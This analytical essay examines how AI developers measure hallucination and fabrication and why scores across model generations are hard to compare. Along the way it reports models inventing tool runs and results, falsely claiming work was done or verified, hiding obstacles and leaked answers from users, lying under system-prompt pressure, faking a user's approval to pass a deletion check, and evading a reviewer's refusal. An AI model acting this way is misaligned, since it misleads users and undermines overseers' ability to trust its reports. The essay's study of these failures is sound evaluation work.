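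OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the versions released in July, describes a simulation of deployment that comes closer to estimating rates in production. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, remove the final reply and have the new model write another. An automatic judge then labels the new replies for various kinds of unwanted behaviour. Conversations with images or other media are excluded. The rest are sampled at random from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, so they are not selected for difficulty.

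One label is for fabricated facts. OpenAI describes their overall rate as very low and wasn't concerned by signs of an increase, partly because many of the replies that the judge flags in this category are false alarms. The judge also relies on the model's written reasoning rather than a web search. It could detect a model whose reasoning shows that it is making up a reference, but an ordinary mistake would leave no such trace. The rate of false claims could therefore be much higher than the low rate of fabricated facts found in the simulation.

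OpenAI could fill the gap by combining the two methods, taking the random sample of conversations from the simulation and checking the new replies claim by claim against the web. The grader's false alarms would then be a serious problem, because they could well outnumber the real errors in easy conversations. Having specialists check a smaller sample could correct for that.

### Errors that users have already reported

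The user-flagged set goes back to the method OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Since July 2026, OpenAI has reported both whether a new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI found that the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. It also found that larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

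We would expect a difference of this kind if training removed particular known mistakes without making the model much more accurate in general. A more innocent explanation is that the flagged error is only one of many that an answer could contain. Suppose the old model repeats the flagged error in 40% of conversations and makes some other error in 50%, independently. It makes at least one error in 70%. If the new model repeats the flagged error in only 20% and is otherwise no better, it still makes at least one error in 60%. The rate of the flagged error has halved, while the share of conversations with any error has fallen by a seventh.

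Checking for a known error is easier than searching an answer for unknown ones, so the grader is probably more reliable on the repeat metric. But a model can do well on this metric by leaving out the detail that was wrong. If a user flagged the wrong publication date for a novel, a new answer that gives no date doesn't repeat the error, even if the user wanted the date.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a clearer improvement for GPT-6 Astra. It found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors. The gains were especially large at very low reasoning settings, where the model spends little time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had noted in August that the lowest settings account for the vast majority of ChatGPT use. Because the gains vary by setting, a single overall figure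 would overstate the improvement for someone who always uses high reasoning effort, or understate it for someone who never does.

Both of Astra's metrics apply to whole answers, and its main hallucination results cover only the flagged conversations. The card therefore doesn't continue the series of claim-level results that began with GPT-5, or show how Astra compares with Sol on the factuality-heavy and high-stakes prompts from August. Like the 2023 set, the flagged conversations also leave out errors that users don't notice, and testing on earlier models' failures tends to overstate a successor's improvement.

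OpenAI included the flagged conversations again in two reports that October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Using the same kind of test across several consecutive releases makes progress easier to follow, provided that the prompts and grader also stay the same.

### Errors that a claim check misses

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) that the GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose a user asks for ten checks on a spreadsheet, and the model can't complete two of them. If it reports that eight checks passed and doesn't mention the others, a grader will find nothing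 false.

Claim-level grading does not penalize a factual answer for leaving out something important. A reply about a medicine might correctly list its benefits and common side effects but omit a dangerous interaction with alcohol. This reply would get a perfect score, and it may score better than one that includes the warning but gets a detail of it wrong. To catch omissions, experts would have to write a list of the points a good answer should cover for every prompt.

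Checking each claim separately can also miss misleading emphasis. Suppose a drug trial failed on its main measure but found improvements on three secondary ones. An answer could describe the three improvements at length and mention the failure only in its last sentence. All four claims would be true, but many readers would conclude that the drug works.

Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connections between them. "The mayor resigned because the bridge went over budget" contains two facts a grader can look up and one causal claim it might not list separately. If the mayor resigned because of ill health, the sentence is false even though both facts are true.

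A claim-level rate gives every error the same weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose. OpenAI partly addressed this in the GPT-5 test by distinguishing major from minor errors, but the grader then had to judge the consequences of an error as well as the facts. The August 2026 tests avoided that judgment by counting answers with any factual error, which means a harmless slip counts as a failure.

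Finally, some claims can't be settled by searching the web. There may be no page about what a minor official said at a meeting in 1974, and pages may disagree about the number of deaths in a recent disaster. Invented details are especially likely to be hard to settle, because there is unlikely to be a page refuting a quotation that a model has just made up. A grader would pass that quotation if it accepted every claim it couldn't refute, but rejecting every claim it couldn't confirm would also penalise true but obscure facts.

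The grader may confirm a false claim when many web pages repeat the same mistake, especially if the model under test learned from those pages. For example, if hundreds of sites carry a false story about an inventor, the model may have learned it in training, and the grader may find it near the top of its search results and count the claim as correct.

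## Tests of faithfulness to documents, tools and the model's own actions

Some claims can't be confirmed or refuted by checking the web. Closed-domain tests mostly avoid this problem because the conversation contains everything the grader needs: the document the user supplied, the output of a tool, or the record of what the model did. In 2023, OpenAI reported only one figure from its closed-domain test of GPT-4, a gain of 29 points, and gave few details. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since described their tests more fully. Some of these tests cover situations that the 2023 test did not, such as a model claiming to have run a program when it had no way to run one.

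### Answers that must rest on a document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can answer a request using only the document that comes with it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts that contractors wrote around web documents in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and run up to 32,000. The requests include summaries, questions and rewriting tasks, whereas the test from the company Vectara covers only summaries. Google keeps half of the prompts private.

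The scoring has four steps:

1. The model receives the document, a request, and an instruction to rely on the document alone.
2. Three judging models (originally Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decide whether the answer deals adequately with the request. If all three reject it, it fails.
3. Each judge checks the answer against the document. One unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole answer.
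4. The final score is the share of answers passed, averaged over the three judges.

Suppose the document states only that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" contradicts it, and "bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. An answer containing either sentence fails, even though the second may well be true.

The second step exists because a model could avoid errors by writing almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the user learns nothing. Disqualifying such answers lowered scores by 1 to 5 points. The check is lenient, and Jacovi and colleagues intended it to remove only the worst answers. In a trial on 450 answers, the three judges individually seem to have recognised between 19% and 37% of the inadequate ones. Since all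 three must agree, the combined check can't catch more than 19%.

They also compared the judges' verdicts on faithfulness with human labels for about 400 answers. The table shows the results for the instructions they chose for each judge.

| Judge | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

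On average, the judges passed 45% of the unfaithful answers and failed 11% of the faithful ones. If those rates held for every model, a flawless model would score about 89%, and one that made something up in every answer would still score about 45%. A true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about four. The rates are rough because only about 60 of the labelled answers were unfaithful. Averaging over three judges dilutes each judge's preference for its own writing, which Jacovi and colleagues put at about 3%, but it doesn't remove their errors in judging faithfulness.

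*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported results for a second version with the same prompts and new judges. The table shows them beside results from two other parts of the suite, in which models answered short questions from memory or with a search tool. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Model | From a document | From memory | With search |
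|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |

The large reductions in errors that Google DeepMind announced for Gemini 3 Pro come from the last two columns. On documents, the new model failed more often than its predecessor. Its share of failed answers was 31.0%, up a fifth from 25.8%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Google has since released newer models, so this may no longer hold, but it shows that a model can become much better at recalling and finding facts while becoming less faithful to a text it is given.

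Cheng and colleagues don't explain the decline. One possibility is that a model with more knowledge adds more facts that are true but not in the document. That would fit Gemini 3 Pro better than GPT-5.1, which also did worse when answering from memory. Separate figures for unsupported and contradictory claims would help to settle the question. The distinction also matters to users, because someone who gets an extra true fact is much better off than someone who gets a misquoted contract.

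FACTS Grounding doesn't directly penalise an answer for leaving out an important point. The suite's image test does. For each of about 1,500 questions about a picture, annotators listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts neither the list, the picture nor common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 57%, but Gemini covered the essential facts more often, in 68% against 60%. On both requirements together they were practically level, at 44% and 46%. A test that looked only for contradictions would have put GPT-5 clearly ahead. (The judge for this test was also imperfect: human annotators disagreed with more than a third of its verdicts that an answer contained a contradiction.)

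### Requests that depend on something missing

A developer can make grading easier by removing the material that a request depends on. If a user asks about a missing attachment, any description of its contents is invented, so the grader doesn't need to compare it with a source or look anything up.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two sets of 500 prompts in which something the request depends on is missing. In the first set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. In the second, an attachment is missing, a template has an unfilled placeholder, or the user refers to an earlier conversation that never took place. The model passes if it points out what is missing.

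Earlier Claude models often failed by inventing an entire exchange with a tool. If a user asked how many customers cancelled in March, the model might write a database query, then a fake reply in a database's format containing the number 212, and then a paragraph about the 212 cancellations. The user could not tell from the format that no database was involved. Mythos Preview consistently told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

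*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview avoided making anything up on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts and 93.8% of the missing-context prompts, which leaves about 76 failures in the first set and 31 in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided making anything up on only 26.0% of the missing-tool prompts.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is unfair because Anthropic had filtered the prompts for cases where that model tended to hallucinate. For the first set, a better baseline is the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best earlier result at 61.8%. The failure rate fell by 60% relative to Haiku 4.5, compared with 79% relative to Opus 4.6. On the second set, the best earlier model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 80.8%, and the failure rate fell by 68% relative to it. Even the 60% and 68% reductions may overstate the improvement if Anthropic's older models share some of Opus 4.6's weaknesses.

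A model could also do well on these prompts by always denying that it has tools or attachments. To rule this out, Anthropic would need matching prompts with the tool connected or the file attached, but it doesn't describe any. The test also covers only part of what Anthropic now means by input hallucination. In April the term referred to mistakes about the model's own situation, such as which tools it has. The test doesn't check whether a model misquotes a file it does have.

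OpenAI had run similar tests on GPT-5 in August 2025. One used CharXiv, a public set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. Another gave the model a browsing task with a broken browsing tool. A third consisted of coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, such as a lack of network access. OpenAI measured the share of answers that misrepresented the situation, and called those answers deceptive.

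| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 64% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on situations like these. It disabled tools, removed important content from requests and set impossible coding tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The table shows that this training worked, but not how far the effect extends beyond the situations OpenAI had thought of.

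OpenAI's fourth test used AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing necessary details. Of the questions on which a model should have abstained, o3 abstained on 44% and gpt-5-thinking on 53%. Although gpt-5-thinking almost always noticed a missing image, it still tried to answer nearly half of the questions it should have declined in this more varied set.

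By September 2026, OpenAI was using a very simple version of the broken-tool test. It gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

The ratio alone doesn't show how common the failure was, and it compares the newer model with a weak predecessor. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-5.6 instances of the model "fabricating research results". Both models lacked the standard instructions that OpenAI adds in its own products to discourage this behaviour. Leaving them out is a good way to compare the models themselves, but both would presumably fail less often in ChatGPT.

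The test measures whether a model discloses that a tool is unavailable, which is related to whether it makes things up but is not the same. A model would fail if it answered correctly from memory without mentioning the unavailable tool, and would pass if it mentioned the problem and then made up an answer.

Later that month, OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test on two cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Luna failed only about three times as often as GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model.

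### A model's reports of its own work

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps and then reporting what they did. The user may read only the report. To check a claim in it, such as that all the tests passed, the user would have to go through a long record of commands and results.

OpenAI's 2026 coding test compares a model's reports about its own work with what happened. The grader checks for false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, verified its work or is still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty, so the rates behind this comparison don't describe normal coding sessions.

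Anthropic covers a wider range of situations by simulating them. For the card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it used one model to investigate another in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. The investigating model plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. In some sessions, the model under test works with real tools on an isolated computer. A judging model then reads each transcript and scores it out of 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

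Tests of faithfulness include measures of input hallucination and of false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. Mythos 5.1 scored significantly lower than earlier Claude models on input hallucination and made fewer false completion claims.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the judge scores nearly every transcript for every kind of behaviour. A conversation about personal finance gets a score for input hallucination even if the model had no file to misreport. Suppose the lowest score is 1, and only a tenth of the scenarios give a model much opportunity to misreport anything. If an old model averages 5 in those scenarios and its successor averages 3, and both score 1 everywhere else, their overall averages are 1.4 and 1.2. The successor does much better in the relevant scenarios, but the overall averages differ by only 0.2, and a different mix of scenarios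 would change both.

A score also reflects how often a behaviour occurs and how serious it is, so an average of 1.2 cannot be converted into an error rate. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

That comparison depends on how realistic the simulations are. Anthropic acknowledges that they underrepresent very long tasks, teams of agents and languages other than English. A model might also behave better when a scenario looks artificial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

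Anthropic also ran an automatic classifier over training episodes to find those in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that all the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. Training tasks also differ from what customers ask for. Still, a fall from 0.59% to 0.18% is easier to interpret than a fall from 1.4 to 1.2 on the audit's scale, because the percentages are shares of episodes.

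An agent that makes fewer false completion claims can still mislead users by omitting how it completed a task. In another test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the project files, for example in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. It did so less often than Claude Opus 5 and more often than Mythos 5, but the sample was too small to establish the latter difference.

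### Telling a mistake from a knowing fabrication

A model that reports running a test that it never ran may have lost track of what it did, or it may internally represent the run as invented while describing it as real. In the first case the model needs a better record of its own actions, while the second suggests that training rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

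The false-premise test in the Mythos Preview card uses made-up concepts, fictional theories and non-existent research, which the short-question tests leave out. Anthropic asks the model about X twice, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then indirectly, with a question that takes X for granted ("How is X typically applied?"). If the model denies that X exists but then explains how people apply it, Anthropic counts the response as dishonest.

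Mythos Preview was honest in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. The test measures inconsistency, so it misses some hallucinations. A model that accepted a fictional theory as real both times would have made two false statements, but it wouldn't count as dishonest.

MASK, a public benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, applies the same idea to statements under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first establish what a model "believes" by asking it neutrally, then put it in a situation that encourages it to lie. Accuracy depends on whether the belief is true, and honesty on whether the model contradicts that belief. Take a bridge that opened in 1932:

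| Date given when asked neutrally | Date given under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Yes | Yes |
| 1932 | 1931 | Yes | No |
| 1931 | 1931 | No | Yes |
| 1931 | 1932 | No | No |

In the third row, the model is wrong but not lying, yet an ordinary factual test would treat it the same as the second row, where the model lies. In the last row, the model gives the correct date but is still dishonest, because it contradicts its own earlier answer. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest.

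*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of situation in MASK's more than 1,500 examples. In one, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Because the facts are in the prompt, no neutral question is needed. This is a closed-domain test in which the model has a motive to be unfaithful. Other examples contain requests for false statistics or test whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already told.

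Claude's results on MASK have gone up and down. Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% for honesty, a drop from Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Mythos Preview then returned to their level with 95.4%. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it to do so. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the moon landing claim was false but treated the request as "low-harm".

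The same model improved on input hallucination but barely changed on closed-book questions, so these tests measure different things. It is debatable how much of the decline on MASK reflects lying in the usual sense, since a developer who asks for a conspiracy theory may want fiction. Anthropic also used the public part of the benchmark, which could have entered the training data.

MASK can detect a lie only when the test itself pressures the model to lie. It can't show whether a model that spontaneously reports a test run that never happened internally represents the run as imaginary. To investigate such cases, Anthropic examined the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes each token. Its tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes the activation at one token in ordinary English. Like other autoencoders, it compresses data into a form from which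 the original can be approximately rebuilt, and here that form is text. A Claude model looks for discrepancies between the transcript and these descriptions, and people review what it finds.

In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It then claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tool for running code. Descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

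The statement must have been false, because the tool was missing. The activations are evidence that the model represented it as false while writing it, which would make it a fabrication rather than a mistake.

Anthropic also found the opposite pattern. In some transcripts, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. This suggests that the model was mistaken about the conversation. Without the activations, the two patterns can look identical. While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model had satisfied a check on deletions by quoting an approval that the user never wrote. The quotation alone doesn't show whether the model had misremembered the conversation or made up the approval to get past the check.

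These readouts call for caution because the system that writes the descriptions generates plausible text and can itself hallucinate. Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that a closely related method can invent specific details of the context. It considers a concept well supported when the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens. Several phrases about the browser game agree with one another, which gives them some support.

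Knowing how often the method wrongly indicates fabrication would help more. Anthropic could apply it to sessions in which the model did run the code and count how often the descriptions mention fabrication. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much weight to give a single striking description. The examples also can't show how common knowing fabrication is, because Anthropic analysed transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

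Finally, information can be present in a model's activations without influencing what the model writes. The activations at "in my runs" may reflect that the session had no tool for running code, even if that played no part in producing the claim. Anthropic could test this by altering the activations directly and observing whether the behaviour changes, as it did in its study of destructive actions by Mythos Preview. If suppressing the representation of fabrication changed how often the model claimed to have run tests it hadn't run, that would be much stronger evidence that the representation influences what the model writes.

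## Why scores from different generations are hard to compare

Almost every result so far compares a new model with an older one. These comparisons measure progress only if the model is the only thing that changed, and usually several other things changed too.

### One model with two error rates

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's answers were wrong. Four months later, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, included new figures for the same model. According to Lyubimova's report on the card for Aigazine, the new rate was 1.1%.

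The two cards describe the test in nearly the same words, and neither explains the gap. The share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. An easier set of prompts or a more lenient grader should have lowered that share, so neither of these obvious explanations seems to account for the gap.

A change in how the grader counted claims fits the figures better. In August, an average answer contained about 7.5 claims, of which about 0.34 were false. If answers still had 7.5 claims in December, a rate of 1.1% would mean only 0.08 false claims per answer. For 7.3% of answers to contain a major error, nearly nine in ten of those false claims would have to be major, each in a different answer. In August, only about one in seven seems to have been major. But if the grader found about 31 claims in each answer, because it split answers into smaller claims or the answers were longer, gpt-5-thinking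 was still making about 0.34 false claims per answer. This is only an inference, and OpenAI may also have changed the prompts and the model version.

Anyone who takes the old model's score from the old card gets a badly wrong picture of GPT-5.2:

| Source of gpt-5-thinking's score | Wrong claims, gpt-5-thinking → GPT-5.2 | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| August card | 4.5% → 0.8% (down 82%) | 4.8% → 5.8% (up 21%) |
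| December card | 1.1% → 0.8% (down 27%) | 7.3% → 5.8% (down 21%) |

OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across cards in the sections on disallowed content in its August 2026 card and the Astra card. Its reasons, such as changes in graders and datasets, apply equally to hallucination tests.

Even documents published on the same day can describe the same model differently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of the new model's answers had no errors, so 6.1% had at least one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 6.2%, and Lyubimova's figure from the card is 5.8%. All three give 8.8% for GPT-5.1, so the relative fall is between 30% and 34%. The wording differs more than the numbers. The launch post says errors were 30% less common, while the card describes GPT-5.2 as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors.

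### Tests that change or disappear

*Honesty & Hallucinations* notes that Anthropic made its false-premise test harder for the Mythos Preview card, so the model's 80.0% can't be compared with scores from earlier cards. Anthropic also ran older models on the new version, so the comparison within the card is fair. But a reader tracking progress over several years has to start a new series of scores with this card.

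The Mythos Preview card also contained four tests of factual recall, three in English and one in 12 languages. The multilingual test was ECLeKTic, a Google dataset built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of its questions wrongly and was unsure on 55.2%. Five months later, the section on factual hallucinations in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card covered only AA-Omniscience.

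The headline figures for that one surviving test aren't directly comparable either. Mythos Preview's 70.8% appears to be its share of right answers, while Mythos 5.1's 0.57 is a net score. A net score of 0.57 could come from a share of right answers above or below 70.8%, so the figures don't show which model knew more.

OpenAI has dropped tests too. The GPT-5 card reported error rates on LongFact, FActScore and SimpleQA, but the hallucination section of the GPT-5.2 card includes none of them. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.2 did badly on these tests or OpenAI preferred prompts from real conversations.

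One good reason to retire a test is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are mostly noise. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes HealthBench as approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommends measuring further progress with HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, which it has found more informative. Hallucination tests can also saturate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing made errors in under 1% of its claims in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. At that level, the grader's mistakes may account for much of the measured error rate. If the grader wrongly rejects 0.5% of true claims, the December rates of 1.1% and 0.8% correspond to actual error rates of roughly 0.6% and 0.3%, a drop of about half rather than 27%.

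When a developer changes a test, it can run the old model on both versions. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with a test of whether coding agents respect a refusal from an automatic reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of cases on the original test and 7.3% on a slightly updated one. Whether the update or chance caused the difference, a reader who compared Sol's score on the original test with its successor's score on the updated one would have misjudged the change between models.

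### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

Hallucination tests often consist of questions that an earlier model got wrong. This can create an improvement out of nothing.

When a developer builds a test from prompts that an old model got wrong, a new model can score better on it without being a better model. For example, two equally good models might each have a 2% chance of error on 500 easy prompts and an 18% chance on 500 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 10%. The old model would fail about 100 of the 1,000 prompts, 10 of them easy and 90 hard. If the developer keeps those 100 as a test, the new model can be expected to fail 2% of the 10 and 18% of the 90, or 16.4 in all, which would look like an 84% drop in errors.

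Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *p* is a prompt's chance of causing an error, the expected error rate on the selected prompts is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. In the example, that is 0.0164/0.10, or 16.4%. If all the prompts were equally hard, it would be 10%.

If the old model's failures were due to chance, running it again on the same 100 prompts removes the effect. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the old model would also fail about 16 the second time, and both models would correctly get the same score.

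Re-running the old model on the same prompts doesn't remove the false improvement when its failures are stable. A model that has learned a wrong date for a battle may give it every time. In the extreme case, all errors are of this kind, and the new model has learned as many wrong facts as the old one, but different ones. The old model then fails all 100 prompts again, and the new one fails about 16. If half of the old model's failures are stable and half are due to chance, it fails about 58 on the second run, so the new model still looks far better.

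Selecting prompts using a third model's failures is fairer, provided that model isn't much more similar to one of the two being compared than to the other. OpenAI took Astra's test conversations from users of "prior models" and doesn't specify which. The selection was about equally hard on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra if those users mostly had models older than Sol, but harder on Sol if they mostly had Sol. Anthropic's missing-tool prompts are clearly unfair to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic filtered them for that model's failures.

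Some filters do not distort comparisons between models. For one test of attempts to bypass safety training, OpenAI removed only the examples on which all its models, including the old GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This barely changes the number of failures for each model. Error rates rise because there are fewer examples, but the ratio between two models' rates stays about the same.

Astra's card contains a much more extreme example of selection, also from outside hallucination. OpenAI used attacking models to write prompts that would get past the defences of earlier GPT models. On one set about biological risks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low rates are expected because of how it made the prompts. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used in training, which is a good way to check that Astra hadn't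 just learned to resist familiar attacks, but the comparison is still biased against Sol.

### Effort, search, wording and versions

For the GPT-5.2 launch, OpenAI ran each model at its highest reasoning effort, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new setting, "xhigh", for GPT-5.2. This comparison is reasonable for a customer who wants the best answer each model can give. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors at equal effort, because some of the gain may come from reasoning longer.

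Most of the gain also depended on web search:

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with errors, with search | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% |
| Answers with errors, without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% |

A company that uses the model through the API without a search tool would have noticed almost nothing of the advertised 30%.

OpenAI used a different rule for Astra's launch post. Forlini quotes its disclaimer: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." For a hallucination rate, that presumably means the lowest rate at any effort setting. Reporting the best of several noisy results makes a model look slightly better than it is, and the bias grows with the number of settings. If a model's true error rate is 4% at each of five settings, and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, the lowest of the five measurements will average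 about 2.8%.

Test settings can change a model's score substantially. In revisions to the same post, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Fortune it was considering restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's creator measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful set of supporting tools and at 63% with the standard set.

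The wording of a request can have a similar effect. In the missing-image test, which counts how often a model answers a question about an absent chart, OpenAI found that the result for GPT-5.2 depended on whether the prompt contained a strict instruction such as "Only output an integer":

| Output instruction | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

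OpenAI says GPT-5.2 gave more weight to following instructions, and a model can't report a missing image if it follows an instruction to answer only with an integer. The new model did worse with or without that instruction, but whether the decline was 20 points or 55 depended on a detail of the prompts that has little to do with hallucination.

Finally, a model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in October 2025 and published a comparison of the August and October versions. It updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026. OpenAI scores those versions separately on disallowed content, and the share of acceptable answers to prompts about gore rose from 60% at launch to 83% in June. In its written account of the hallucination results, however, OpenAI refers only to "GPT-5.5 Instant", without specifying the version. For its system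 cards, OpenAI generally tests the latest version of an older model and notes that scores may differ slightly from those at launch.

The reported score for the same model can differ substantially between cards. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 in the August 2026 card and 60.5 in the Astra card a month later. The August card covers the ChatGPT version, but a July version remained in use in OpenAI's coding tool. The Astra card may refer to that July version or to a higher reasoning effort. Astra scored 64.7, so its lead over Sol is 10.7 points using the August card's score and 4.2 using the Astra card's.

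### Test material in the training data

A published test tends to favour newer models. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, so a model trained before then can't have learned from it, but any later model might have. If a model would normally answer 50% of the questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of them, it will score 55%. This five-point increase is as large as many of the gains developers report between generations.

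A test can also resemble the training data without sharing any items with it. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI discloses that two of its tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) came from the same data it had used for training. On one, the Instant model's score rose from 57.5% to 99.7% in one generation. OpenAI warns that such results don't represent how well a model handles new attacks. It gives no comparable information about the source of its hallucination prompts.

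Developers can look for leakage by comparing scores on old and new material. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known software vulnerabilities, but 5.5% on an internal version limited to vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI believes that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the first score. The two tests also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. To check a hallucination test for leakage, a developer could write new questions about old facts, matched in difficulty to the published questions.

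A model that can search the web may also find the test and its answers online. In a biology test that allows browsing, OpenAI blocks a list of websites and uses a classifier to inspect the model's browsing records. Private prompts from user conversations mostly avoid this problem.

### How much could be chance

Suppose a developer gives each of two models 500 independent questions, and both err on about 25%. The standard error of the difference between their rates is

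√(0.25 × 0.75/500 + 0.25 × 0.75/500) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.4 points, so a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be chance.

Asking both models the same questions can reduce that margin a great deal, because some questions are hard for everyone and tell us nothing about which model is better. Only the questions on which exactly one model fails matter. Let *b* be the number that only the old model fails, *c* the number that only the new model fails, and *n* the total. The difference in error rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

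√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

If the old model fails 125 of 500 questions and the new one fails 110, with 95 failures in common, then *b* is 30 (questions only the old model fails) and *c* is 15 (questions only the new model fails). The difference is 3 percentage points, with a margin of 2.6. With separate sets of questions, the margin would be over 5 points, so a 3-point difference would mean little. Using the same questions helps more when the models' failures overlap more, and would not help if their failures were unrelated.

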